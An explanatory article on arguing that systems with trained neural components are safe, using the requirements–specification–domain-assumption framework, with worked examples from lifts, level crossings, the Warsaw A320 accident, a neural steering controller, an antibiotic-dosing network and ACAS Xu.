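# How a learned component's specification and assumptions about its environment are used to argue that a system is safe

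## Requirements, specifications and assumptions about the world

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from a programmer's instructions. Today it is usually a neural network. Carmakers use such networks to find the lane ahead or choose a steering angle, and somebody has to argue that a car like this is safe enough before it goes on the road. Developers in many industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case can be prose or a diagram in a special notation.

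One common safety argument is that if the network meets its specification, and certain assumptions about the surrounding world are true, then the whole system has the desired property, such as the car never leaving the road. This form of argument is older than neural networks in cars and comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Its vocabulary dates from the 1990s.

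### The world, the machine and what they share

The argument needs a distinction between the machine and its environment, which the software engineer Michael Jackson drew in *The meaning of requirements* (1997). The machine is what developers build, a general-purpose computer plus the software that turns it into the device somebody wants. The environment, or world, is the part of reality that the machine will interact with and in which people will observe its effects. A lift controller's world contains the floors, shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. The world of an aircraft's electronics includes the pilot, wings, air, landing gear and runways.

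The machine and the world meet only in what Jackson calls shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. When the lift controller switches the motor on, a single event happens in both the software and the motor switch. Likewise, a floor sensor in the shaft and a bit in the computer's memory share a state. One side controls each shared phenomenon, so the machine controls the motor switch while the world controls the sensor. Much of the world lies outside this interface. The machine cannot detect that a passenger has tired of waiting and walked away. Even the position of the lift car, which is what people care about, reaches the controller only through the sensors.

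Given this division, three kinds of statement can be distinguished by their vocabulary. A requirement, R, is a condition on the world that the customer wants, such as the lift coming to a floor when someone presses the button for that floor, and it can be stated without mentioning a computer. A specification, S, states what the machine must do and refers only to the shared phenomena. Domain assumptions, D, describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does, and they may mention anything in the world, shared or not. In Jackson's terms, borrowed from grammar, R and S are in the optative mood, which expresses wishes, and D is in the indicative mood, which states facts. In a warning that matters for cars, he adds that D must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running in it, and that new machines change traffic patterns and people's habits in ways that are hard to predict.

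A specification is narrower than the everyday use of the word suggests. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. That is a good requirement but not a specification, because the turnstile sends a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and when a visitor first pushes the barrier, but not when the visitor gets through. Jackson and Zave's first rule is that everything a specification mentions must be shared with the machine. Their second is that the machine must directly control whatever the specification constrains, so the requirement cannot be read as an order to make visitors pay. The conditions for acting must also depend only on the past, since a machine has no access to future events.

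The mechanism prevents anyone from entering without first pushing, and from pushing while the lock is on. So a machine can keep entries from exceeding payments without observing entries, by keeping the lock on unless coins outnumber pushes, provided it can lock again before the next visitor pushes.

### From D and S to R

Jackson's lift shows the same reasoning with numbers in it. D contains these facts, among others:

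- With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it.
- A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off, and then halts.

S requires the controller to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor at the wanted floor, and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The motor then goes off, and the car coasts for 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The car's position does not appear in S, so this conclusion also depends on D, which relates the motor and sensor to that position.

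In symbols the claim is

D, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ (logicians happen to call it a turnstile) means that R follows by deduction from the statements on its left. The reasoning that establishes it is a satisfaction argument. Jackson himself writes E, for environment, in place of D. The letter D and the name "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" appear in a university course by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. Pamela Zave, Jackson's co-author, has told the history herself. According to Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, the work began with a joint paper on domain descriptions in 1992 and matured into a full framework in a paper of 1997, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, a group that included Jackson and Zave, then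 published a condensed version. The definitions from the 1997 paper are still in classroom use. In University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a specification is a property that developers can implement directly and that supports the satisfaction of the requirements.

Jackson insists that the relation is entailment and not mere implication. Godfrey and his co-authors use the example of a level crossing. The requirement R is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification S is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The assumptions D are that the gate takes 10 seconds to come down and that trains move more slowly than 20 metres per second. A train then needs more than 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres, so R follows. If the speed limit is removed from D but every train on the line happens to be slow anyway, the gate will still be down in time,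 and the implication "if D and S, then R" is still true. But its truth now depends on a fact that nobody wrote down, and it will become false without warning if the railway buys faster trains. Entailment means that R follows from the written D and S with no further knowledge of the world. The speed of the trains therefore has to go into D, where somebody can check it.

The formula also requires D and S to be consistent with each other, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. Suppose D includes the facts that the crossing's controller has no power, and so issues no commands, between midnight and five, and that a goods train passes at two every night. S requires a command whenever a train is 200 metres away. These statements cannot all be true, so D and S together entail both that the gate is down for the goods train and that it is up. A proof of R from these premises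 is formally valid but does not show that the crossing is safe.

Consistency alone is still a weak requirement, because it only takes a single history in which D and S both hold. If the goods train might or might not come, a night without it is enough to make D and S consistent, even if the controller has no way to satisfy S when the train does come. A designer needs the machine to have, for every course of events that D allows on the world's side, some response that satisfies S and that D does not rule out.

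### Three things to show

A safety claim based on the formula requires showing that the component meets S, that D is true of the world, and that D and S together entail R. Each needs a different kind of evidence. An engineer can check the crossing's controller against S on a bench, using simulated signals. Checking D requires timing the real gate and trains, and work on the controller provides no evidence for it. A mathematician can check the entailment by reasoning alone. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish this kind of proof about a model from proving that the model is correct, which here means showing that D is true.

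If the specification S and the assumptions about the world D do not together entail the requirement R, the argument can be repaired by strengthening S, strengthening D or weakening R. Strengthening D is dangerous because a new assumption is easy to write down and makes the proof easier, but the work of checking whether it is true is left to someone else.

Assumptions also differ in how reliable they are. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes three kinds. Domain properties hold because of natural law. Domain hypotheses could turn out to be false; his example is that nobody uses a handbrake below minus 50 degrees. Expectations prescribe behaviour to people or devices that the machine cannot control, as in "The driver shall press the accelerator if he or she wants to start". The only way to make such a statement true is to train the people concerned or give them written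 procedures.

His running example, an automatic handbrake, also shows that the formula can hold when the requirement itself is wrong. The requirement, R, is that the brake shall release when the engine speed rises. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so if someone turns on the cooling in a car parked on a hill, the brake will release and the car will roll. This can happen even if the component meets S, D is true and the entailment is sound.

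The level crossing also shows why engineers call safety an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system in its environment and not to any single component. On a line with the same controller but trains running at 30 metres per second, a train would cover the 200 metres in about 6.7 seconds and reach the crossing more than 3 seconds before the gate was down. The controller would still meet S, and inspecting it alone would reveal no fault, because the danger lies in the relation between the controller, the gate motor and the timetable.

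### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

The standard example of a false D is the accident of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw with 70 people on board. The official account is Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). A storm front was crossing the airfield. Air traffic control had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and the crew had added 20 knots to their approach speed. The flight recorder showed a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, against an operating limit of 10. The right main wheels touched the wet runway 770 metres past its threshold. The left main leg registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

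The thrust reversers and the ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy its lift, did not begin to work until then. The wheel brakes took hold about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and burned. One pilot and one passenger died.

Spoilers and reversers should not deploy in the air, so the aircraft's control logic locked them until sensors indicated a landing. The reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers of both main legs were under load. The spoilers could deploy only when each main leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms or the wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. The crew could not override the lock. At Warsaw the pilot had banked right against the crosswind, so the aircraft landed on one leg, and at that speed the wings were still carrying too much of the weight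 for the other leg to compress.

For the reversers the argument fits in three lines:

- R: the crew can use reverse thrust when the aircraft is on the runway, and cannot use it in flight.
- S: release the reversers exactly when the switches on both main legs indicate load.
- D: the switches on both main legs indicate load exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

R follows directly from D and S. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and the braking devices came on within seconds of their conditions being met. S therefore held, but D was false for nine seconds.

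The word "exactly" combines two assumptions. The first is that if there is load on both legs, the aircraft is on the runway. This protects against reverse thrust in flight, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The second is the converse, that an aircraft on the runway has load on both legs. Stopping depended on this assumption, and it failed. One could move the problem to the meaning of "on the runway", but not remove it, by objecting that the aircraft was not properly on the runway for those nine seconds. The Main Commission itself writes that the bounce of the right gear gave the crew a false impression of having landed. The phrase had one meaning for the pilots and another in the control logic. Jackson warns that a term like "flight" or "sale" can seem clear in conversation and still leave cases that nobody can classify.

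The Warsaw aircraft's thrust reversers depended on load alone, and wheel speed was only an alternative trigger for its spoilers. A simpler version of the story used in teaching does not match this. Godfrey and colleagues describe an unnamed airliner whose reverse thrust depended on pulses from turning wheels, and whose wheels slid on a wet runway instead of turning. The Warsaw aircraft's tyres did slide on the water, probably from the start of the rollout, and this lengthened the stop. The accident report is inconsistent about the wheel brakes. In its narrative, they start working only at a wheel speed of 72 knots, but its description of the braking system excludes that threshold and gives another, 0.8 of a computed reference speed.

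The commission named the crew's decisions and actions, rather than the logic, as the cause, and found that the crew could still have abandoned the landing and gone around. It treated design features that limited the use of the brakes, and a manual that gave too little information on longer landing distances, as secondary factors that affected what the crew did. It also recommended that the manufacturer look into allowing emergency use of the spoilers and reversers regardless of the sensor conditions. This would change S by adding a pilot's command as a new shared event, and it would add to D the assumption that pilots give the command only when they are on the ground.

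### When the component is trained

Programmers wrote components of the lift, the gate and the Airbus from a specification. Jackson asks that a specification reduce to sentences of two forms: "whenever condition c is true, cause event e within time t" and "whenever c is true, do not permit e". The machine must be able to work out whether c is true from the past of its shared phenomena. A programmer can turn such sentences into instructions, and a reviewer can check which sentence each instruction serves. The way people made the component is therefore part of the case that it meets S.

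To train a learned component, engineers choose a type of network, a set of examples and a measure of error. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until the error on the examples is small. The specification S affects the network only to the extent that someone had it in mind when choosing the examples or the measure, and no weight corresponds to a clause of S. Evidence that the component meets S therefore has to come from tests or mathematical analysis of the finished network.

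A learned component may also have no S to meet. Suppose a network takes a camera image and reports how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and the obvious demand is that the report be accurate to within, say, 20 centimetres. By Jackson and Zave's first rule, this demand is not a specification of the network, because it refers to the car's true distance from the centre, and the network shares only pixel values with the world. In the four-variable model of the computer scientist David Parnas and his colleagues, which van Lamsweerde sets beside Jackson's, the distance is a monitored variable of the environment and the pixels are an input variable of the software. A calibration curve relates the two kinds of variable for a pressure gauge, but nobody can write down the relation for a camera on a public road. Developers instead have a collection of images labelled with the right answers,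 and any S that people state later describes what they hope the network learned from those images. Godfrey and colleagues accordingly class S as informal for machines that learn. If the camera is counted as part of the component, the input is the scene itself and the 20-centimetre demand becomes a legitimate S. But whether the component meets that S then depends on light, rain and dirt on the lens, and no bench test can reproduce all of those conditions.

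A steering network also works in a closed loop, meaning that its output changes the world and so changes its next input. If it steers slightly wrong, the next image is taken from a slightly wrong position on the road and may look unlike anything in the training data. Accuracy on separate images therefore does not show that the car will stay in its lane. The satisfaction argument has to cover the car's motion over time, and D has to include how the car responds to steering.

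Developers of automated vehicles keep D manageable by restricting the vehicle to an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, under which it is meant to operate. A narrower domain requires fewer assumptions, and people have a better chance of checking them. But the restriction is itself an assumption, and in van Lamsweerde's terms often an expectation about somebody's behaviour. The 10-knot tailwind limit at Warsaw was a similar restriction, and the crew landed in a stronger tailwind even though the cockpit instruments displayed the wind.

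## A worked argument for a car steered by a neural network in a cross-wind

A car on a straight road in a changing cross-wind is an old test problem for arguments of this form. Boyer, Green and Moore (1990), in *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program*, modelled a short steering program together with the wind, and used a theorem prover to show that the vehicle never strays more than three units from its course. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, replaced the program with a neural network and proved, using only school algebra, that the car still never leaves the road.

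### Splitting the proof in two

Daggitt and colleagues write the whole system as 𝒲(𝒮(𝒩)), meaning a network 𝒩 inside conventional software 𝒮 inside a model 𝒲 of the physical world. They want the system to have a safety property Φ. To get it, they choose a property ψ of the network alone and prove two statements:

ψ(𝒩)  and  for every f, ψ(f) implies Φ(𝒲(𝒮(f)))

Their 𝒮 is not the specification S. The symbols translate as follows.

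| Symbol in the paper | What it stands for | Place in D, S ⊢ R |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒩 | the trained network | the component, written N below |
| 𝒮 | the conventional software around it | part of D |
| 𝒲 | the model of the physical world | part of D |
| ψ | the property of the network alone | S |
| Φ | the safety property of the whole system | R, together with the limits on wind and sensor error, which belong to D |

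ψ(𝒩) is the claim that the component meets its specification, and the statement about every f is the entailment. Because f can be any function, the entailment does not depend on how engineers built or trained the network. If they retrain it, they have to prove ψ again for the new version, but the rest of the proof still holds. Neither statement shows whether D is true of a real road.

### The car, the wind and the road

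The model moves in steps of equal length. It keeps track of the car's position across the road, measured from the centre line, its sideways velocity, the wind speed and the latest sensor reading. In each step:

1. The wind speed changes by some amount, the wind shift.
2. The car moves sideways by its velocity plus the new wind speed.
3. The sensor returns the car's new position plus some error.
4. The network takes the new reading and the previous one, and outputs a change in velocity.

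Here, "wind speed" means the distance the wind would carry a passive vehicle in one step. This definition comes from an account of the 1990 version of the problem by Imandra, the company behind one of the theorem provers used for it.

The assumptions D are that the car follows these rules of motion, that it starts at rest on the centre line with no wind, that the wind shifts by at most 1 per step in either direction, and that the sensor error is at most 0.25. The requirement R is that the car stays on the road. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same car, makes the road 6 units wide and counts the car as on it while its position is within 3 units of the centre.

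The specification S is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < N(new, old) + 2 × new − old < 1.25

where N(new, old) is the network's output. The expression 2 × new − old equals new + (new − old), which is the latest reading plus the distance between the last two. It predicts the next reading on the guess that the car will move as far again as it just did. The network's output has to cancel that prediction to within 1.25. If the readings were 1 and then 1.5, for example, the prediction is 2, and the network may output anything between −3.25 and −0.75.

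This S passes Jackson and Zave's tests for a specification. It mentions only the readings and the output, which the network shares with the world, and it constrains only the output, which the network controls. It can also be satisfied whatever the wind does, because it always allows an output of exactly old − 2 × new.

That formula is itself a good controller, so this task doesn't require a neural network. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, calling the size of their network, over 20,000 nodes, "complete overkill". They argue that a realistic controller would have further goals, such as passing through certain points on the road, and that R would stay the same while the network took more inputs.

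### The induction

A proof that the car never leaves the road has to cover journeys of any number of steps, so it uses induction. Some condition must be true at the start, and if it is true after one step, it must be true after the next. The right condition is hard to find. Bounding the wind speed or the car's velocity will not work, because the model lets both grow without limit. In a long storm, the wind speed might reach 50 while the car's velocity is near −50.

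The solution is to bound a sum. Let

q = position + velocity + wind speed

Here q is the car's position after the next step if the wind does not shift. The induction hypothesis is that q lies strictly between −2 and 2, the car's current position is within 3 of the centre, and the latest reading is within 0.25 of that position. At the start every quantity is zero, so the hypothesis holds.

Now suppose it is true after some step, and write p for the position, v for the velocity, w for the wind speed, r for the reading and e for the error in that reading. A prime marks the values one step later. The new position is

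p′ = p + v + w′ = q + (wind shift)

Since |q| is less than 2 and the shift is at most 1, |p′| is less than 3 and the car is still on the road. The new reading differs from p′ by at most 0.25, so its magnitude is less than 3.25, as is the old reading's. Both inputs are inside the range that S covers, so the bound in S applies to the network's output.

It remains to show that q is still small. By definition,

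q′ = p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + v + N(r′, r) + w′

The rule of motion gives v + w′ = p′ − p, so the velocity and the wind speed drop out:

q′ = N(r′, r) + 2p′ − p

The network does not receive the true positions, only the readings r′ = p′ + e′ and r = p + e. Substituting these gives

q′ = [N(r′, r) + 2r′ − r] − 2e′ + e

The bracket has absolute value less than 1.25 by S. The errors add at most 2(0.25) + 0.25 = 0.75, so |q′| is less than 2 and the condition holds again. By induction, it holds after every step, and the car never leaves the road.

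Imandra's proof for the 1990 controller has the same structure. That model uses whole numbers and has no sensor error, so the condition is a list of 13 permitted pairs, each consisting of a position and the sum of velocity and wind speed.

The proof also shows where the figure 1.25 comes from. The road extends 3 units from the centre. A wind shift can use up 1 of them and the sensor errors 0.75, which leaves 1.25 for the network. In general, if the half-width is h, the largest wind shift is g and the largest sensor error is e, the network's allowance is

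h − g − 3e

and S has to cover readings up to h + e. The sensor error counts three times because the prediction uses the new reading twice and the old one once.

Daggitt and colleagues' formal version of R treats the car as a point. If the units are metres, as in Vehicle's tutorial on this example, *Exporting to Agda*, then a car 1.8 metres wide with its centre 3 metres from the middle of the road has half its body over the edge. To keep the whole car on the road, its centre must stay within 2.1 metres of the middle, which reduces the network's allowance from 1.25 to 0.35. R also permits strange driving. In steady wind with a perfect sensor, a network that meets S could hold the car 1.2 units off centre forever, or swing it from 1.2 on one side to 1.2 on the other at every step. The theorem about the neural car does not exclude this, but Boyer, Green and Moore excluded it for their program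 by proving a second theorem, that the vehicle returns to its course if the wind stays steady for at least four sampling intervals.

The guarantee has no time limit because the induction covers every step with one calculation, but a person has to find the condition that makes it work. Automatic tools can analyse a network and its surroundings together by computing every state the system could reach, step after step. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools can rarely handle more than a few hundred steps and slow down badly as the system becomes more complex.

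### Doubling the sensor error

If the sensor can be off by 0.5 instead of 0.25 and nothing else changes, the same algebra gives only |q| < 1.25 + 1.5 = 2.75, so the next position could be almost 3.75. The table shows that the car can actually get there, starting from rest on the centre line with a previous reading of zero.

| Step | Wind shift | Position | Sensor error | Reading | Outputs that S allows | Network's output |
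|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −2.25 to 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 to 2.75 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.74 | | | | |

By the second step the car has not moved, but according to the readings it has moved a full unit to one side and will keep going. The network corrects for this nonexistent drift, the wind shifts in the same direction, and the car ends up 0.74 units beyond the edge of the road. The network meets S throughout, and the car leaves the road because the sensor breaks the assumption in D.

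A car with this worse sensor can still stay on the road. With the exact controller, old − 2 × new, the bracket in the formula for q′ is zero, so |q| never exceeds 1.5 and the car stays within 2.5 of the centre. But this depends on a fact about the controller that is not in S, so D and S no longer entail R.

Strengthening S can repair the argument. With an error of 0.5, the network's allowance is 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, for readings up to 3.5. Engineers would have to check the network against this tighter bound, and probably retrain it first. When the error reaches two thirds of a unit, the allowance is zero and no network can meet a specification of this form with a strict inequality, so the system needs a better sensor or a wider road.

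### Checking the network and checking the rest

The induction assumes S, so the argument must also show that the trained network satisfies it. Tests alone cannot show this, because there are infinitely many pairs of readings between −3.25 and 3.25. Daggitt and colleagues use Marabou, a program that solves logical constraints about neural networks, to search for a counterexample, meaning a pair of readings in that range for which the output breaks the bound. They run two queries, one for the upper limit and one for the lower.

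Such a search is possible because these networks are commonly built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is known which units output zero, the whole network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can decide whether any input breaks a linear bound. The solver splits the problem into cases according to which units output zero, and uses bounds to rule out large groups of cases at once. If it finds no counterexample, none exists. In Daggitt and colleagues' 2022 experiment, Marabou settled both queries in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. They chose Marabou partly because S relates the output to the inputs. Faster verifiers cannot handle such a condition because they compute the range of outputs for a whole region of inputs.

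Daggitt and colleagues carry out the induction in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person. They prove the car's safety in four of these programs: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Proof assistants handle induction well but struggle with large networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024), a later account of the same software, reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. The proof assistant therefore receives only a name for the network, the type of its inputs and outputs, and the statement that it meets S, not the network's 20,000 nodes.

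The solver and the proof assistant therefore need the same S in different languages, and training the network may require a third version. Before Vehicle, people wrote these versions separately and judged informally that they agreed. Vehicle is a language for writing S once, and its compiler turns S into a penalty for training, queries for Marabou and a statement for the proof assistant. The penalty is useful because networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone, but it does not guarantee that they will learn it.

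Even for the car this judgement is not trivial, because engineers usually rescale a network's inputs. In the version from 2024, the software converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If a and b are the rescaled new and old readings, the condition on the output becomes

2.75 < output + 16a − 8b < 5.25

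An expert on cars could not easily tell that this formula is about staying on a road. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a proof in physical units to a proof in the network's units. A person could convert a formula this short by hand, but networks can have tens of thousands of inputs.

### What has to be trusted at the join

In VerSAILLE, an earlier method by Samuel Teuber and colleagues, people combined the solver's result with the system proof by hand. Vehicle automates this step, but the proof assistant still does not check the solver's work. Rocq, for example, takes it as an axiom that the network meets S. If Marabou has a bug and misses a counterexample, Rocq will accept a proof of a false theorem. Some solvers can now produce a certificate, a record of their reasoning that another program can check, and Daggitt and colleagues hope to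 pass such certificates to the proof assistant.

The Vehicle compiler has to be correct too. Its developers have proved in Agda that the translations into training penalties and solver queries preserve the meaning of the specification, but they have not done the same for the translation into the proof assistants' languages. Daggitt and colleagues offer a short proof on paper for part of that translation, assuming that the compiler's type checker works properly. They argue that the risk is low because the language is small.

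The argument also requires the network in the car to be the one that Marabou checked. Vehicle stores a hash of the network's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Agda and Rocq can check this record, so a proof fails if someone retrains the network and forgets to verify it again. The links to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not yet have this protection. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues also noted that a careless or malicious user could edit the exported statement in the Agda file without Vehicle detecting it.

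The most awkward problem is rounding. The proofs are about real numbers, or fractions in Agda, while a computer in a car rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that a verifier can be correct in theory and still fail to cover every output the deployed network produces. Every verifier known to its authors has this weakness. For the car, the algebra suggests a remedy. If rounding can change the network's output by at most 0.05, it is enough to verify S with 1.20 in place of 1.25. But someone then has to establish the 0.05 limit for the car's particular chip and software, which becomes another assumption in D.

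### A device that doses an antibiotic

In the car example, the environment changes in discrete steps and follows linear rules. To show that the method can handle more than this, Daggitt and colleagues apply it to a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. A neural network chooses the dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. R requires that the concentration never exceed a safe limit, even between doses.

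The drug's concentration follows a curve and not a sequence of steps. After a single dose, it is

dose × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where t is the time since the dose, V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The specification S requires that the concentration at the time of the dose, plus the peak that the new dose will cause on its own, does not exceed the limit.

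The proof is by induction over doses. The concentration is safe until the next dose by the induction hypothesis. After that dose, the contributions of all the earlier doses only fall, so their sum never exceeds its value at the moment of the dose. The new dose never contributes more than its peak, so the total is at most the sum that S limits. This needs an assumption in D that doses are far enough apart for each to have peaked before the next one.

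The proof took about 1,200 lines in Rocq, which has well-developed libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. The peak involves irrational numbers, which Marabou cannot handle, so S uses slightly rounded values, and the Rocq proof shows that the rounding is conservative. With the parameters in the paper's appendix, a dose raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 times its size, against a limit of 30. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, and Daggitt and colleagues trained it with the penalty that Vehicle generates from S. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for all time.

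The properties that Marabou verified do not imply the S that the safety theorem needs. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so the researchers adapted the properties they gave it. As printed in the appendix, the adapted version requires the dose to be always greater than zero, and less than 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. But S permits no dose at all when the concentration is exactly at the limit. The concentration could therefore exceed its limit of 30 by at most about 0.00004, which is medically meaningless, and a slightly different theorem could probably allow for it. Still, a reader has to compare the two versions by hand to find the mismatch, which is the kind of work that Vehicle is meant to make unnecessary.

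The assumptions about the patient are also stronger than those about the car. The equation treats the body as a single volume of blood, which Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The network in the model receives the exact concentration that the equation predicts, with no allowance for measurement error like the car's 0.25, so the theorem does not cover a device whose blood test is slightly wrong.

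### Why the method suits two numbers and not a camera image

Both networks take a few numbers with a known physical meaning. For the car, D links the network's input to the world through the simple assumption that the reading is the position plus an error of at most 0.25. The induction uses this assumption twice, once to show that the readings stay within 3.25 and once to replace the true positions with readings in the formula for q′.

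Suppose the network received camera images instead. The corresponding specification would begin "for every image taken when the car is one unit to the left of the centre", but, as with the lane-keeping network described earlier, nobody can write down which images those are. Quantifying over all possible images would not help, since most are noise that no camera on a road would produce, and there is no correct steering output for them. A faster solver would not help either, because it would still have no S to check. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method is not currently easy to apply to computer vision for this reason, and describe their car as a toy scenario.

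An engineer could keep the proof by using one network to estimate the car's position from the image and another to steer from that estimate. The same S would apply to the steering network, and Marabou could check that network. But the sensor error would then be the image network's error, which the proof requires never to exceed 0.25 in any conditions the car meets. The evidence for an image network is usually its error rates on sample images, which do not rule out larger errors on other images. As the table of steps shows, two readings with an error of 0.5 can be enough to put the car off the road.

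## Finding a specification strong enough to imply safety

The numbers in the car's specification came from working out what the safety proof required. Engineers more often start by listing things that a network obviously ought to do and checking whether it does them. In simulations of ACAS Xu, one of the most studied examples in the field, researchers found that a network can pass such checks and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

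### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of the ACAS X family that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Its designers worked out the best advisory for every situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table takes up over 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes five numbers (the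 distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver of that name and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Like Marabou, Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a property. It avoids most case splits by letting the values before and after a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent, then repairing them. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

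| | Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises some turn | 42 | held |
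| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the aircraft behind it, the network advises some turn | 42 | held |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | held |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the network advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | held |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | no answer in time |
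| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the network advises weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | failed |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the network advises a strong left turn even after a weak right | 1 | held |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the network advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | held |

The failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real discrepancy with the table. It had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

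The requirement R for such a system is that the two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, which here means coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. Most of the ten properties have little to do with R, because they limit unnecessary or excessive advisories. Only properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 require a turn, and only under narrow conditions. Property 3 applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and the aircraft are flying toward each other, each at 960 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time, so if the two are at the same altitude, no advisory can keep them 500 feet apart. Property 5 applies when the aircraft are between 250 and 400 feet apart at the same altitude, which is already a near mid-air collision. A network could therefore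 satisfy both properties and still give no warning until it was too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

Katz and colleagues did not claim to have verified that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. They suggested doing this by combining their solver with another group's analysis of ACAS X.

### Searching backwards from a collision

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the closed loop of aircraft and networks. Its domain assumptions D favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship (the aircraft with ACAS Xu) also keeps a constant speed, and it follows every advisory immediately and perfectly. The sensors have no error.

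They first altered the system slightly by rounding positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has only a finite number of possible inputs, and checking it is a matter of running it on each of them. The search goes backwards in time:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small cells. With grid steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells.
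2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. Run the networks on every grid point in that earlier region, and discard the points where they give a different advisory.
4. Repeat the process from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

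The rounding may have caused the collision in an encounter found this way, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original system. If no collision occurred, they halved the grid steps and searched again.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the original system failed too. In one case, the ownship was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get away. A longer range might have prevented this. In a more worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second was overtaking an ownship flying at 114, and the ownship was already clear of its path. Based on the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away if the ownship had flown straight. The system turned the ownship back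 into the intruder's path, and a minute later the two were about 250 feet apart.

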